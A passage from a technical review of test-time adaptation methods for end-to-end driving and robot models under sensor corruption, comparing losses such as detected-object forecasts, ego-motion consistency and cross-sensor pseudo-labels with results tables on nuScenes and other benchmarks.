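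EvoPSF then selects the objects that matter most to the plan. The planner computes an attention weight for each detected object, which sets how strongly that object's features influence the path, and EvoPSF keeps the 35 objects with the largest weights. For each of them it takes the position that the model predicted for the next frame, $(\hat{x}_j, \hat{y}_j)$, and the position where the detector finds the object once that frame arrives, $(x_j, y_j)$. The loss adds up the differences:

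$$L = \sum_{j:\; s_j > 0.5} \big( |\hat{x}_j - x_j| + |\hat{y}_j - y_j| \big)$$

Here $s_j$ is the detector's confidence in object $j$ at the next frame, and the sum covers only objects with a confidence above 0.5. If the model predicted a cyclist at (12.0, 3.0) and the detector finds the cyclist at (11.4, 3.1) with high confidence, that cyclist adds 0.7 to the loss. Because the loss uses absolute rather than squared differences, its gradient with respect to each coordinate has the same size whether the error is 10 centimetres or 10 metres, which limits the effect of a badly wrong detection.

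Jin and colleagues compared EvoPSF with the unadapted model and with a method that minimises the entropy of the plan. Each cell below gives the L2 error in metres, then the collision rate in per cent.

| nuScenes test | Unadapted | Plan entropy | EvoPSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.607 / 0.097 | 0.635 / 0.131 | 0.606 / 0.090 |
| Trained in Singapore, tested in Boston | 0.89 / 0.20 | 0.92 / 0.22 | 0.86 / 0.18 |
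| Trained in Boston, tested in Singapore | 1.20 / 0.38 | 1.24 / 0.40 | 1.18 / 0.34 |
| Artificial rain | 0.794 / 0.149 | 0.803 / 0.156 | 0.787 / 0.128 |
| Artificial fog | 1.606 / 0.763 | 1.654 / 0.820 | 1.598 / 0.749 |
| Artificial snow | 1.621 / 1.084 | 1.744 / 1.139 | 1.607 / 1.070 |

EvoPSF improved both measures in all six tests, but the improvements under corruption were tiny. Fog added 1.0 metre to the error, and EvoPSF removed 8 millimetres of that, or about 1%. It removed about 1% of the added error in snow and about 4% in rain. The only substantial recovery was in the collision rate in rain, where EvoPSF removed about 40% of the increase, but that increase was just 0.05 percentage points.

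The small step size of 0.0000003 may explain part of this. It probably also keeps the updates from doing much harm.

When the model moved from Singapore to Boston, using every object instead of the top 35 raised the L2 error from 0.857 to 0.866 metres and did not change the collision rate of 0.177%. The forecasts worsened more, with a combined score for detecting and forecasting road users falling from 0.297 to 0.240, below the unadapted model's 0.282. Jin and colleagues suggest that distant or weakly related objects add noise to the update. Selecting objects seems worthwhile, though 35 is still a lot of road users and the selection reduces the plan's error by less than a centimetre.

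Updating at every frame, without the entropy trigger, barely changed the L2 error (0.856 metres) and raised the collision rate slightly, to 0.182%. The run took only 2% longer, so either each update takes little time or the trigger rarely prevents one.

### A charge and a reply

Jin and colleagues argue that Centaur, which reduces the planner's uncertainty about direction, may reinforce incorrect decisions. Their results give this some support, since reducing the plan's entropy made both measures worse in every test. But they applied a simple method modelled on Tent and Centaur to a different planner, SparseDrive, and they don't describe grouping paths by direction, which is Centaur's main idea. The results are therefore stronger evidence against naive entropy minimisation on SparseDrive than against Centaur.

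A defender of Centaur could reply that EvoPSF takes its targets from the same impaired detector. Suppose fog makes the detector place every vehicle 10% too close, so a lorry 40 metres ahead appears at 36. The forecast starts from the wrong position and the next detection has the same bias, so the two agree and the loss is close to zero. A pedestrian whom the detector misses in the next frame adds nothing to the loss either. The comparison can detect inconsistency between frames, but it mostly misses errors that stay constant.

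EvoPSF's confidence filter is meant to deal with unreliable detections. When Jin and colleagues let low-confidence detections serve as targets in an ablation, the standard detection score fell from 0.121 to 0.020, the L2 error rose from 0.857 to 1.126 metres, and the collision rate rose from 0.177% to 0.548%. EvoPSF therefore still relies on confidence, as Centaur does, but it uses the detector's confidence rather than the planner's, and a degraded camera affects the detector more directly. EvoPSF does have an advantage when a detection is sound and the forecast was wrong, because the target then contains information that the forecast lacked.

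### The car's own motion as a target

A target that doesn't pass through the detector would avoid this problem, and the car's own position is one. A car can measure its movement with wheel sensors, inertial sensors and satellite positioning, and mud on a camera lens doesn't affect any of these. Fang and colleagues built their method, P²-TTA (perception–planning test-time adaptation), around this measurement. It minimises the sum of two losses:

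$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(q_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert \hat{p}(\theta) - p_{\text{obs}} \rVert^2$$

$$h(q) = -q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q)$$

The first term is the entropy of the perception outputs. Each $q_i$ is the probability of a separate yes-or-no answer, for example that a candidate object is a pedestrian. In the second term, $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the car's current position and $\hat{p}(\theta)$ is the position the previous frame's plan gave for the current time. P²-TTA reruns the model on the previous frame's input to get $\hat{p}(\theta)$, so that it can compute how changing the weights $\theta$ would have moved the planned position. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 by default.

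Suppose the earlier plan put the car 5.0 metres straight ahead, and the car is now 4.4 metres ahead and 0.2 metres to the left. The squared distance between the two positions is $0.6^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.40$. Its gradient with respect to the planned position points directly away from the observed position and grows with the error, regardless of the probabilities the model gave.

The entropy term can make an important mistake worse. If $q_i$ is the sigmoid of a score $z_i$, the derivative of $h$ with respect to $z_i$ is $-q_i(1-q_i)z_i$. This is positive when $q_i$ is below 0.5, so the update lowers the score. If noise has reduced the probability of a real pedestrian to 0.4, the update reduces it further. The motion term can have the opposite effect. If the model misses the pedestrian and therefore plans to drive straight on where the driver braked, the squared gap is large, and its gradient passes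 back through the planner into the perception layers. In UniAD, about 25,000 of the 30,000 adjustable parameters are in the perception and shared layers.

### Results on six models

Fang and colleagues tested P²-TTA on six models with severity-5 Gaussian noise on the camera images:

| Model | L2 clean (m) | L2 noisy (m) | L2 adapted (m) | Collisions clean (%) | Collisions noisy (%) | Collisions adapted (%) |
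|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 3.28 | 5.29 | 4.60 | 1.61 | 5.13 | 4.03 |
| UniAD | 0.94 | 1.38 | 1.25 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| DistillDrive | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| SparseDrive | 1.13 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 0.85 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The mean recovery rate is 36.4% for L2 error and 30.0% for collisions. CoIRL-AD inflates the L2 figure, since noise barely affected that model, but the collision figure is almost the same without CoIRL-AD. The model also has no perception output with trained probabilities, so it adapted on the motion term alone, and its results don't test the combined loss. On UniAD, adaptation removed 0.13 of the 0.44 metres of L2 error that the noise added.

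SparseDrive had the highest collision recovery of the six, at 45.5%, but this figure is less certain. Fang and colleagues scored that model at the end points of its paths, using only frames with a complete 3-second future. In a separate ablation with the same model and noise, the recovery was 27.3%, and the error figures were lower throughout.

P²-TTA also helped under other visual corruptions. Mean L2 recovery was 57.6% in fog, 26.0% in snow and 24.7% under brightness changes, and mean collision recovery was between 20% and 32%. The fog figure again includes percentages of small losses. For example, DiffusionDrive recovered 80% of its lost accuracy in fog, which amounted to 4 centimetres.

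These gains are much larger than EvoPSF's, but the experiments don't show that the car's own motion is the better target, because the artificial weather differed greatly. SparseDrive's error was 0.63 metres in Fang and colleagues' fog and 1.61 metres in Jin and colleagues' fog. P²-TTA also uses a far larger step size, 0.01, and updates only normalisation parameters.

Running established TTA methods with and without the motion term tests it better. With the term, all three methods recovered more of UniAD's lost L2 accuracy, and two of them also removed more of the added collisions. Using only perception entropy as the loss, Tent recovered 2.3% of the lost accuracy and removed 1.5% of the added collisions. With the combined loss, those figures rose to 15.6% and 10.5%. For EATA, Tent's successor, L2 recovery rose from 6.8% to 13.5% and collision recovery from 16.7% to 31.8%. For SAR, another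 successor, L2 recovery rose from 4.5% to 15.8%, but collision recovery fell from 13.6% to 10.5%. The runs with the combined loss could also change some planning layers, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

### What each loss contributes

In an ablation on UniAD, Fang and colleagues tested the two losses separately, both with plain updates and with stabilisation. Stabilisation keeps the weights close to those of a slowly changing teacher model and rejects updates that don't reduce the motion loss. The table gives recovery rates under severity-5 noise.

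| Loss | L2, plain | Collisions, plain | L2, stabilised | Collisions, stabilised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception entropy | 11.4% | 4.5% | 1.4% | 18.9% |
| Motion consistency | 13.6% | 4.5% | 20.2% | −6.3% |
| Both | 13.6% | 21.2% | 29.5% | 34.8% |

With stabilisation, the motion consistency loss alone brought the planned paths closer to the recorded ones (lower L2 error) but made collisions slightly more frequent. The entropy loss alone reduced collisions but hardly changed L2 error. Using both losses recovered more performance on both measures than the sum of their separate effects.

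The collision rate rises from 0.95% to 0.99%. The nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 frames, so the difference is two or three plans, and nearly all of it comes from the 3-second horizon. That is too small to show that motion consistency makes driving more dangerous. The safer reading is that it recovered a fifth of the lost L2 accuracy without reducing collisions.

Another ablation supports this reading. With the full method, UniAD's collision rate was 0.72% at the default weighting ($\lambda = 1$). When Fang and colleagues gave the motion term ten times that weight, the rate was 0.93%, almost as high as with no adaptation.

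The stabilised entropy result doesn't isolate the effect of entropy either, because that run still used motion consistency to choose which updates to keep, even though it wasn't in the loss. Observed motion may therefore be more useful for reducing collisions as a check on updates than as a target, but the run also used limits from the teacher, which could explain the difference.

ST-P3 and SparseDrive don't show the same trade-off with plain updates. On ST-P3, the entropy loss alone recovered 26.4% of the lost L2 accuracy and removed 27.8% of the added collisions, while the motion loss alone achieved 25.9% and 26.4%. On SparseDrive, each loss recovered 20.0% of the lost L2 accuracy, and motion did somewhat better than entropy on collisions (24.2% against 18.2%). Fang and colleagues don't report results for either loss alone with stabilisation on these two models, so the evidence for the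 trade-off comes only from UniAD.

The motion loss may reduce L2 error more than collisions because it trains the model to predict the next point on the same recorded path used to measure L2 error. Avoiding a collision requires knowing where the obstacles are, which the car's own movement reveals only indirectly.

On nuScenes, a model can also get a low L2 error with little information about its surroundings. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that 73.9% of the data is straight driving. They built a small network that received the car's speed, acceleration, heading and driving command but no images. Its average L2 error was 0.35 metres, against 0.46 for the best version of UniAD in their comparison. They also fed blank images to VAD, another end-to-end model that receives the car's speed. Its detection score fell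 to zero, but its L2 error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed reading raised the error to 3.19 metres. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) had already described a planner without camera or lidar input whose average L2 error was about 20% lower than that of perception-based methods.

If noise makes a planner overestimate how far the car will travel by 10%, a few comparisons with the measured position can correct the scale. The L2 error then falls on every straight road, although the model's perception has not improved. A lower L2 error can also conceal planned paths that leave the road. The image-free network of Li and colleagues had a lower L2 error than UniAD, but its planned paths crossed the road edge in 2.9% of cases, against 1.6% for UniAD.

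### A human's motion and the car's own

The motion term has a more basic limitation in these tests, because a human drove the car in the nuScenes recordings. Fang and colleagues state that the planner under test does not control the recorded motion. The position $p_{\text{obs}}$ is therefore where a competent driver, who could see the real road clearly, chose to go. Planners such as UniAD are originally trained to imitate such drivers, so the motion term supplies the same kind of expert label as that training, one frame late.

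In closed loop, the car follows its own plan. P²-TTA compares the current position with the plan that the same weights produced one frame earlier, and a controller has spent the time since then steering the car along that plan. The observed position is the planned one plus a tracking error $e$, which comes from things like a slippery road or slow brakes:

$$p_{\text{obs}} = \hat{p} + e \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lVert \hat{p} - p_{\text{obs}} \rVert^2 = \lVert e \rVert^2$$

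The loss now measures how well the car followed the plan and contains little information about whether the plan was good. If the car follows the plan perfectly, the loss is zero for every plan, including one that leads into a parked van. The stabilisation would then reject every update, including the entropy updates, because no update can reduce a loss of zero.

Suppose noise hides a van parked half in the lane, and the model plans to drive 5.0 metres straight ahead before the next frame. In the recording, the driver slowed down and moved over, so the car is 4.0 metres ahead and 0.8 metres to the left. The squared gap between the plan and the recorded position is 1.64, which produces a strong correction in the right direction. On the road, the car follows the model's plan and travels 4.95 metres straight ahead. The squared gap is then only 0.0025, and the small correction slightly reduces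 the distance the model predicts but carries no information about the van.

Fang and colleagues don't make this argument, which is an inference from the protocol and the formula, but some of their other results fit it. Adaptation reduced L2 error by 1.9% on average even on clean images. It also helped when they trained SparseDrive only in Boston and tested it on uncorrupted images from Singapore. In the One-North district, for instance, L2 error fell from 1.06 to 0.90 metres. Extra labels from local drivers would help in both cases, but the support is weak because the entropy term was also active. Driving scores also rose in a small closed-loop test, but there was no ablation to show which loss was responsible.

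Li and colleagues raised a related objection to planners that take the car's past path as an input. They point out that in a recording, a human driver produced that path, not the model. The objection is stronger when the past path is the training target.

The car's motion can still be informative in closed loop when something other than the latest plan determined it. If a safety driver takes over, or a separate emergency system brakes, the gap between the planned and actual positions reflects a real correction. Comparing the two over a longer horizon would also help. A plan made 40 metres before the van might go straight through it, but by 15 metres the camera may show the van clearly enough for the car to steer around it. The car's position 3 seconds after the first plan would then reflect information that the first plan lacked. P²-TTA looks back only one frame, which leaves little time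 for the plan to change in this way.

### Closed-loop checks in robotics

EvoPSF compares the positions of other road users, which remain informative in closed loop because they are mostly outside the car's control. More generally, a model can predict the outcome of an action instead of the action itself. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, studied robots that plan by predicting the outcome of each candidate action. In their main task, a robot pushes an object to a goal. After each push, the model can compare the predicted outcome with the real one, and the two can differ even when the robot follows the plan exactly.

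To find out what such training corrects, they tried several actions from the same state and split the prediction error into an offset shared by all the actions and a part that varied with the action. Correcting the shared offset alone gave 91% of the planning gain of AdaJEPA, an existing test-time training method. Part of the offset was specific to each episode, and carrying the correction for that part into the next episode didn't help and sometimes hurt. A car might learn a correction for a dirty lens that becomes harmful once rain cleans the lens.

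Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, reversed the comparison, using an earlier prediction to correct a later one. Their model plans a robot arm's movements from camera images, carries out the first part, and then plans again. The unused remainder of the old plan covers the same moments as the start of the new one. If the image suddenly degrades between the two plans, the old remainder still comes from a clean view, so their method, SALT, trains the model to reproduce it from the degraded view. When a corruption began, the old remainder was about half as far as the new plan from the plan the model would have made with a clean image (0.64 against 1.29 in their distance measure).

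In simulation, SALT raised one robot model's average success rate across five kinds of image corruption from 43.9% to 53.2%. Training the same model on its current output, with the same update procedure, gave 42.9%. As an upper reference, Lee and colleagues trained the model on the plan it would have made from a clean image, which gave 56.9%. A deployed robot couldn't know that plan. In trials with a real arm, they turned the lights out or covered a camera partway through the task. Average task progress under physical disturbances like these was 0.51 without adaptation and 0.62 with SALT.

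These tests were in closed loop, and the target was still the model's own prediction. That prediction was useful because the model had made it before the failure. A car could do the same when a branch suddenly lands on a camera, because it would still have the last few seconds of path it planned with a clear view. That path would soon be out of date in traffic, since it couldn't account for a pedestrian who stepped out after the branch fell. A car that starts its journey in fog would have no clean plan to learn from.

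## The case for letting a working sensor teach a failed one

Even when a car starts its drive in fog, one sensor may work better than the others, and its outputs can serve as targets for them. Darkness ruins camera images but doesn't affect lidar, and the camera still works normally when a lidar loses most of its beams. The healthy sensor's targets are computed without the damaged part of the model and are available for the current frame.

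The healthy sensor can be either the camera or the lidar. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Yang, 2026), a TU Delft master's thesis, cites one benchmark in which cameras degraded more than lidar, even in bad weather, and another study in which weather degraded lidar more. A method therefore needs a way to choose which sensor supplies the training target, as well as a way to train the other sensor on it.

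### From two predictions to one label

In *MM-TTA*, Shin, Tsai and colleagues (2022) developed an early version for 3D semantic segmentation, the task of giving every lidar point a category such as road or car. One network processes the images and another processes the lidar points. The method projects each lidar point into the image and takes the camera features at that spot, so every point gets one prediction per sensor.

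Simpler losses have problems when one sensor fails. Running Tent on each network separately makes both predictions more confident, and where they disagree it can push them further apart. A loss that pulls the two predictions together treats them as equally reliable, so a wrong camera prediction can make a correct lidar prediction worse.

MM-TTA instead keeps two copies of each network. The fast copy takes its normalisation statistics straight from the test data and receives the gradient updates. The slow copy starts from the original values and moves 1% of the way towards the fast copy at each update. The average of their predictions gives the sensor's candidate label, and their agreement gives its trust score:

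$$\zeta = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{D_{\text{KL}}(S\,\|\,F)+\epsilon} + \frac{1}{D_{\text{KL}}(F\,\|\,S)+\epsilon}\right)$$

$S$ and $F$ are the probabilities from the slow and fast copies, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. In the "hard" version, the sensor with the higher $\zeta$ supplies the label. The "soft" version averages the two sensors' predictions, weighted by $\zeta$. If neither score reaches a threshold, the method skips the point. Otherwise both networks train towards the same label, updating only their normalisation layers.

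Suppose a lidar point lies on a bush at night. The camera's slow copy gives "car" a probability of 0.7 and "vegetation" 0.3, while its fast copy gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The lidar's two copies agree more closely, giving "car" 0.20 and 0.25. The camera scores about 5 and the lidar about 139, so even the soft version gives the lidar 96% of the weight. Both networks therefore train towards "vegetation".

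The score measures how little recent data have changed a network's answer, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is right. If a leaf blocked the camera, both copies could choose the same wrong category. Even if they disagreed at first, the slow copy would close half the gap in 69 updates if the fast copy stopped changing. At ten updates a second, that takes about seven seconds, and trust in the camera would rise even though its view had not improved. Shin and colleagues tested changes of sensor hardware, shifts from synthetic to real data, and shifts from day to night, but not a sensor that breaks during the drive.

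In *Multi-Modal Continual Test-Time Adaptation for 3D Semantic Segmentation* (2023), Cao, Xu and colleagues objected that MM-TTA assumes the new conditions stay fixed. In their example, the camera's predictions are better at first, but lidar's become better once the light changes. Their method, CoMAC, stores a centroid for each category, which is the category's average feature vector, initially computed from the training data. CoMAC gives more weight to a prediction if its features lie close to the centroid of the predicted category.

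The centroids have to adapt to the weather without drifting too far from clean data. CoMAC keeps a queue of recent confident features for each category and recomputes the centroid from it. At random moments, it also adds back features sampled from the training statistics. On the harder of Cao and colleagues' two benchmarks, CoMAC beat earlier methods by 6.9%. The training statistics give CoMAC a reference that MM-TTA lacks, but a failed sensor that produces confident features can still distort the centroids.

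### What the healthy sensor passes on

*Learning-on-the-Drive* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2023) used lidar to train a visual model on data from an off-road vehicle. Its system, ALTER, predicts how hard each patch of ground is to cross. Lidar measures this well up to about 30 metres, beyond which its points are sparse and noisy. Cameras cover much longer distances, but a visual model trained in one landscape often fails in another.

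As the vehicle advances, its lidar measures ground that a camera image from a few seconds earlier showed only in the distance. ALTER gives that ground a cost based on its height, slope and flatness. Anything at least a metre tall gets a cost of 10, and lower ground gets between 0 and 6. ALTER then projects the costs back into the older image as labels, which reach up to 100 metres along the route. The labels are delayed, as in trajectory prediction, but here the lidar supplies them and the camera's model learns from them.

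Chen and colleagues tested ALTER on four 75-second sequences from real drives, two in the forests of Pittsburgh and two in the dry hills of San Luis Obispo, California. After 45 seconds of learning, ALTER's predictions were on average 43.4% better than those from lidar alone and 164% better than those of a visual model that didn't adapt. The figures measure predictions on recorded data, so they don't show whether the vehicle would have driven better.

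The cameras in those comparisons worked, and only the scenery was new. When mud covers the lens, ALTER detects the problem by checking the visual model's loss over the last 20 seconds, and if the loss is too high, it relies on lidar instead. Chen and colleagues found this check critical because training on an obstructed view can corrupt the visual model.

Yang's thesis reverses the direction, using cameras to teach a damaged lidar. Yang used UniBEV, a detector designed to tolerate a missing sensor, cut the nuScenes lidar from 32 beams to 8, and left the cameras unchanged. Yang then tried two ways of retraining only the lidar encoder.

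With pseudo-labels, the detector finds objects from the camera features alone, and Yang keeps the boxes with a confidence above 0.4. The lidar encoder then trains until the detection head produces similar boxes from the 8-beam data. With feature mapping, a separate network first learns on clean data to predict the 32-beam lidar features from the camera features. The 8-beam encoder then trains to match those predictions. Feature mapping seems to provide the richer signal, since it covers every cell of the bird's-eye grid, while pseudo-labels cover only the detected objects.

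Each cell below gives two scores, both from 0 to 1. The first is mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well the system finds objects without false alarms. The second is the nuScenes detection score, which also accounts for errors in position, size, orientation and speed.

| Inputs to the detector | 32 beams | 8 beams, unadapted | 8 beams, feature mapping | 8 beams, pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
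| Lidar only | 0.582 / 0.653 | 0.176 / 0.395 | 0.186 / 0.365 | 0.199 / 0.374 |
| Camera and lidar | 0.642 / 0.685 | 0.391 / 0.516 | 0.368 / 0.482 | 0.431 / 0.520 |

Yang's main result is that pseudo-labels improved lidar-only mAP by 13.1%, compared with 5.6% for feature mapping. These gains recovered about 6% and 2% of the lost mAP, and the detection score fell in both cases. The result with both sensors matters more for a car. In that setting, pseudo-labels recovered 16% of the lost mAP, while feature mapping made the detector worse than no adaptation.

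Feature mapping struggled partly because of its target, lidar features. Even on clean data, the predicted lidar features gave an mAP of only 0.331, lower than the 0.350 that UniBEV got directly from camera features. The predicted features located objects only roughly. Over four object categories, average precision was 11% lower than with real lidar features when a detection could be up to 4 metres off, but 82% lower when the limit was half a metre.

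Camera pixels don't record distance, so the camera features for a car form a streak along the line of sight. The mapping network is trained to minimize squared error, so its best prediction is the average over all the possibilities. For example, if real lidar features would be 8 in the one cell that holds a car and 0 in the others, and the images leave four cells equally likely, the best prediction is 2 in all four. UniBEV's detection head, which Yang kept frozen, had learned from sharp peaks rather than spread-out values like these.

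Bringing the encoder's features closer to this target restored some of the lost objects in Yang's feature maps, but it also washed out the background and made the channels more alike. The squared error weights every cell equally, including the many that contain nothing of interest, so a closer average match can still be a worse input for the detector. The pseudo-label loss passes through the detection head, so its gradient favours changes that affect the boxes. The resulting features didn't match the original lidar features very well and produced many false positives, but they gave better detections than the mapped features.

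Pseudo-labels also passed on the camera's weakness at locating objects precisely, which is the main thing a car needs lidar for. With the half-metre limit, lidar-only average precision over the same four categories fell from 0.20 to 0.15 under both methods. With the 4-metre limit, it rose from 0.33 to 0.42 with pseudo-labels and to 0.38 with feature mapping. The lidar encoder found more objects but placed them less precisely, and its average position error grew from 0.44 to 0.61 metres with pseudo-labels.

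The comparison between the two methods is somewhat uneven because Yang used a step size 20 times larger for pseudo-labels, though different losses can need different step sizes. Both runs took four to five days, so this was retraining for a known fault rather than adaptation on the road. The retraining also used the same scenes on which UniBEV had originally learned from true labels, so the camera's boxes were probably better than they would be on an unfamiliar street.

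### Choosing which sensor to trust

Yang knew that the lidar was the damaged sensor, but a car has to find this out for itself. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Adaptation Against Multi-Modal Reliability Bias*, let the fusion layer settle it. They argue that adjusting normalisation layers can't fully repair a corrupted input, so the model should learn to rely on it less. Their method, READ, updates the attention weights that decide how much each part of each input contributes to the fused features. For a batch of $B$ samples, where $p_i$ is the probability of the top-ranked output for sample $i$, the main loss and its derivative are

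$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \ln\frac{e\gamma}{p_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i} = \frac{1}{B}\ln\frac{\gamma}{p_i}$$

The derivative is negative above the threshold $\gamma$, so an update raises probabilities above $\gamma$ and lowers those below it. Unlike a plain pseudo-label, this avoids reinforcing uncertain predictions. READ shifts attention towards whatever makes confident fused outputs more confident, without comparing the sensors directly. This helps only if those outputs rely on the healthy sensor.

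AdaPGC, the method in Li and colleagues' 2026 paper that separates reliability from availability shifts, compares the sensors explicitly. It models each category's features with a Gaussian distribution, separately for each sensor and for the fused features, and updates the distributions as data arrive. Each set of Gaussians yields its own prediction. AdaPGC treats the sensor whose prediction is further from the fused one as less reliable, and trains that sensor's features to match the other's. The gradient doesn't flow into the other sensor's encoder, which stays unchanged.

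The Gaussians also give a way to replace the fused features when one sensor is missing. If $z_m$ is the feature vector from the sensor that still works, the estimate for category $k$ is the conditional mean

$$\hat{z}_{F|m,k} = \mu_{F,k} + \Sigma_{Fm,k}\,\Sigma_{m,k}^{-1}\,(z_m - \mu_{m,k})$$

Here $\mu_{F,k}$ and $\mu_{m,k}$ are the averages of the fused features and the working sensor's features for that category. $\Sigma_{m,k}$ is the covariance matrix of the working sensor's features, and $\Sigma_{Fm,k}$ is the covariance between the fused features and the working sensor's features. For example, suppose each is a single number, with an average of 5 for the fused feature and 3 for the sensor feature. If the sensor feature's variance is 1.6 and the covariance is 0.8, a sensor feature of 4 gives an estimated fused feature of $5 + (0.8/1.6)(4-3) = 5.5$.

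The category is unknown, so AdaPGC makes this estimate for every category, scores each one with the fused Gaussians, and weights the scores by the working sensor's probabilities. It then averages the result with the working sensor's direct prediction.

The formula needs statistics from earlier frames in which both sensors worked. AdaPGC starts with identity matrices for both $\Sigma$ terms and with the same mean for the fused and single-sensor features, so at first the estimate is just $z_m$. A car that lost its camera an hour into a trip would have the statistics, but a car that started with a dead camera would not.

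READ and AdaPGC have been tested only on classifying actions and audio-visual events, using video and sound rather than camera and lidar data. Li and colleagues used two datasets, Kinetics50, with 50 kinds of human action, and VGGSound, with 309 kinds of event. They also tested MM-TTA. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent. In the last two rows, between 50% and 90% of the samples lacked either video or sound.

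| Test | Unadapted | MM-TTA | READ | AdaPGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics50, corrupted video | 59.9 | 54.5 | 62.5 | 66.7 |
| Kinetics50, corrupted sound | 69.3 | 69.4 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| VGGSound, corrupted video | 56.0 | 32.0 | 56.9 | 57.7 |
| VGGSound, corrupted sound | 25.6 | 7.6 | 32.4 | 37.5 |
| Kinetics50, missing input | 64.9 | 63.2 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| VGGSound, missing input | 47.6 | 45.8 | 44.4 | 48.1 |

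AdaPGC improved on the unadapted model in every row, but by only 1.3 and 0.5 points when an input was missing. READ improved results when inputs were corrupted but made them slightly worse when inputs were missing. MM-TTA's collapse on VGGSound shows that cross-sensor labels can fail badly, although Shin and colleagues designed the method for a very different task, with thousands of points per frame and far fewer categories.

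AdaPGC's choice of sensor beat chance under every type of corruption that Li and colleagues tried. It might do worse on the road, because AdaPGC uses the fused prediction as its reference. According to *CCF* (2026), a common type of camera-lidar detector relies heavily on lidar and can degrade sharply when lidar does. Suppose a car has stopped in the lane ahead. A faulty lidar gives an empty lane a probability of 0.9, the camera gives a stopped car 0.8, and the fused prediction gives an empty lane 0.7. The camera's prediction is further from the fused one, so AdaPGC would mark the camera as unreliable and train it to match the lidar, which missed the car.

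### A driving model that picks its own teacher

*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) applied cross-sensor targets to a complete driving model. The model is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text, in this case the coordinates of a planned path. It receives three front camera views, along with lidar and radar data drawn as top-down images.

To adapt, the model writes one path from lidar alone, one from the cameras alone and one from all its inputs. The method multiplies the probabilities of the text fragments in each path and treats the path with the highest product as the most reliable. That path's probabilities then become the training target. Liao and colleagues did this offline, on 32 random samples from the test data, before evaluating the model.

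The experiments simulated six conditions on nuScenes, each at three severities. Five corrupted both cameras and lidar, while darkness corrupted only the cameras. On clean data, the model had an L2 error of 0.39 metres and a collision rate of 0.14%.

| Condition | L2, unadapted (m) | L2, adapted (m) | Collisions, unadapted (%) | Collisions, adapted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
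| Brightness | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Snow | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Fog | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Rain | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Motion | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Collisions fell in all six conditions, while L2 error rose slightly in five. The exception, darkness, is doubtful because the paper's detailed results list adapted errors of 0.41, 0.42 and 0.88 metres at the three severities, which average 0.57, not the reported 0.50. Adaptation probably left the L2 error in darkness unchanged.

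Most of the reductions in collisions are also small in absolute terms. Each test covered 5,689 frames, so a drop of 0.03 percentage points means about two fewer plans with a collision. In brightness and snow, the adapted model collided slightly less often than the original did on clean data, which suggests that some of the gain is chance or has little to do with repairing a sensor. The best evidence comes from the heaviest darkness, where the collision rate fell from 0.46% to 0.32%, or about eight fewer plans. The argument for letting a working sensor teach a failed one also applies most clearly there, because the lidar was intact.

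Liao and colleagues don't report how often each of the three answers was chosen as the target, or what happens if the combined answer is always used, so it is unclear how much the choice of teacher contributed. The extra sensors seem to have mattered more than adaptation. A camera-only version of the model averaged a collision rate of 0.25% over the six conditions, compared with 0.18% for the full model and just under 0.15% for the adapted one. The average L2 error fell from 0.56 to 0.44 metres with the extra sensors and stayed there after adaptation.

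### When no sensor is healthy

Heavy snow scatters laser pulses and hides the scene from cameras at the same time. In *Repair Before You Fuse*, Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) ran camera-lidar detectors on KITTI-C, a driving dataset with simulated corruption. One detector, Focals Conv-F, scored 85.9 out of 100 for finding cars in clean data. It still scored above 81 with Gaussian noise on only the camera or only the lidar. Its score fell to 34.6 in snow, 42.0 in rain and 45.1 in fog. A second detector, MVX-Net, dropped from 78.6 to 27.3 in snow.

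In such weather the less damaged sensor may still be a poor teacher, and a test that only ranks the sensors can't detect this. AdaPGC's rule always selects one of the two as more reliable, and RoboDriveVLM always has a most probable answer. MM-TTA can discard points for which neither sensor reaches its threshold. But the model would hardly adapt if most points were discarded, and steady but wrong answers from both sensors would still pass the threshold.

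## The case for leaving the deployed weights fixed

When heavy snow degrades both camera and lidar data, a car has no reliable target for updating its network's weights, and it may not be able to detect this. Engineers who want to keep the deployed weights fixed therefore prefer to prepare the network for sensor failures before release and to change how the car drives when that preparation isn't enough, so that the network on the road is the one the company tested.

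### Training for a missing sensor

Many camera-lidar detectors fail without lidar because nothing in their training forced them to manage without it. Cha, Joo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble*, report results as the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which runs from 0 to 100 and combines mAP with five kinds of error:

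$$\text{NDS} = 100 \times \frac{1}{10}\left(5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5} \big(1 - \min(1, e_k)\big)\right)$$

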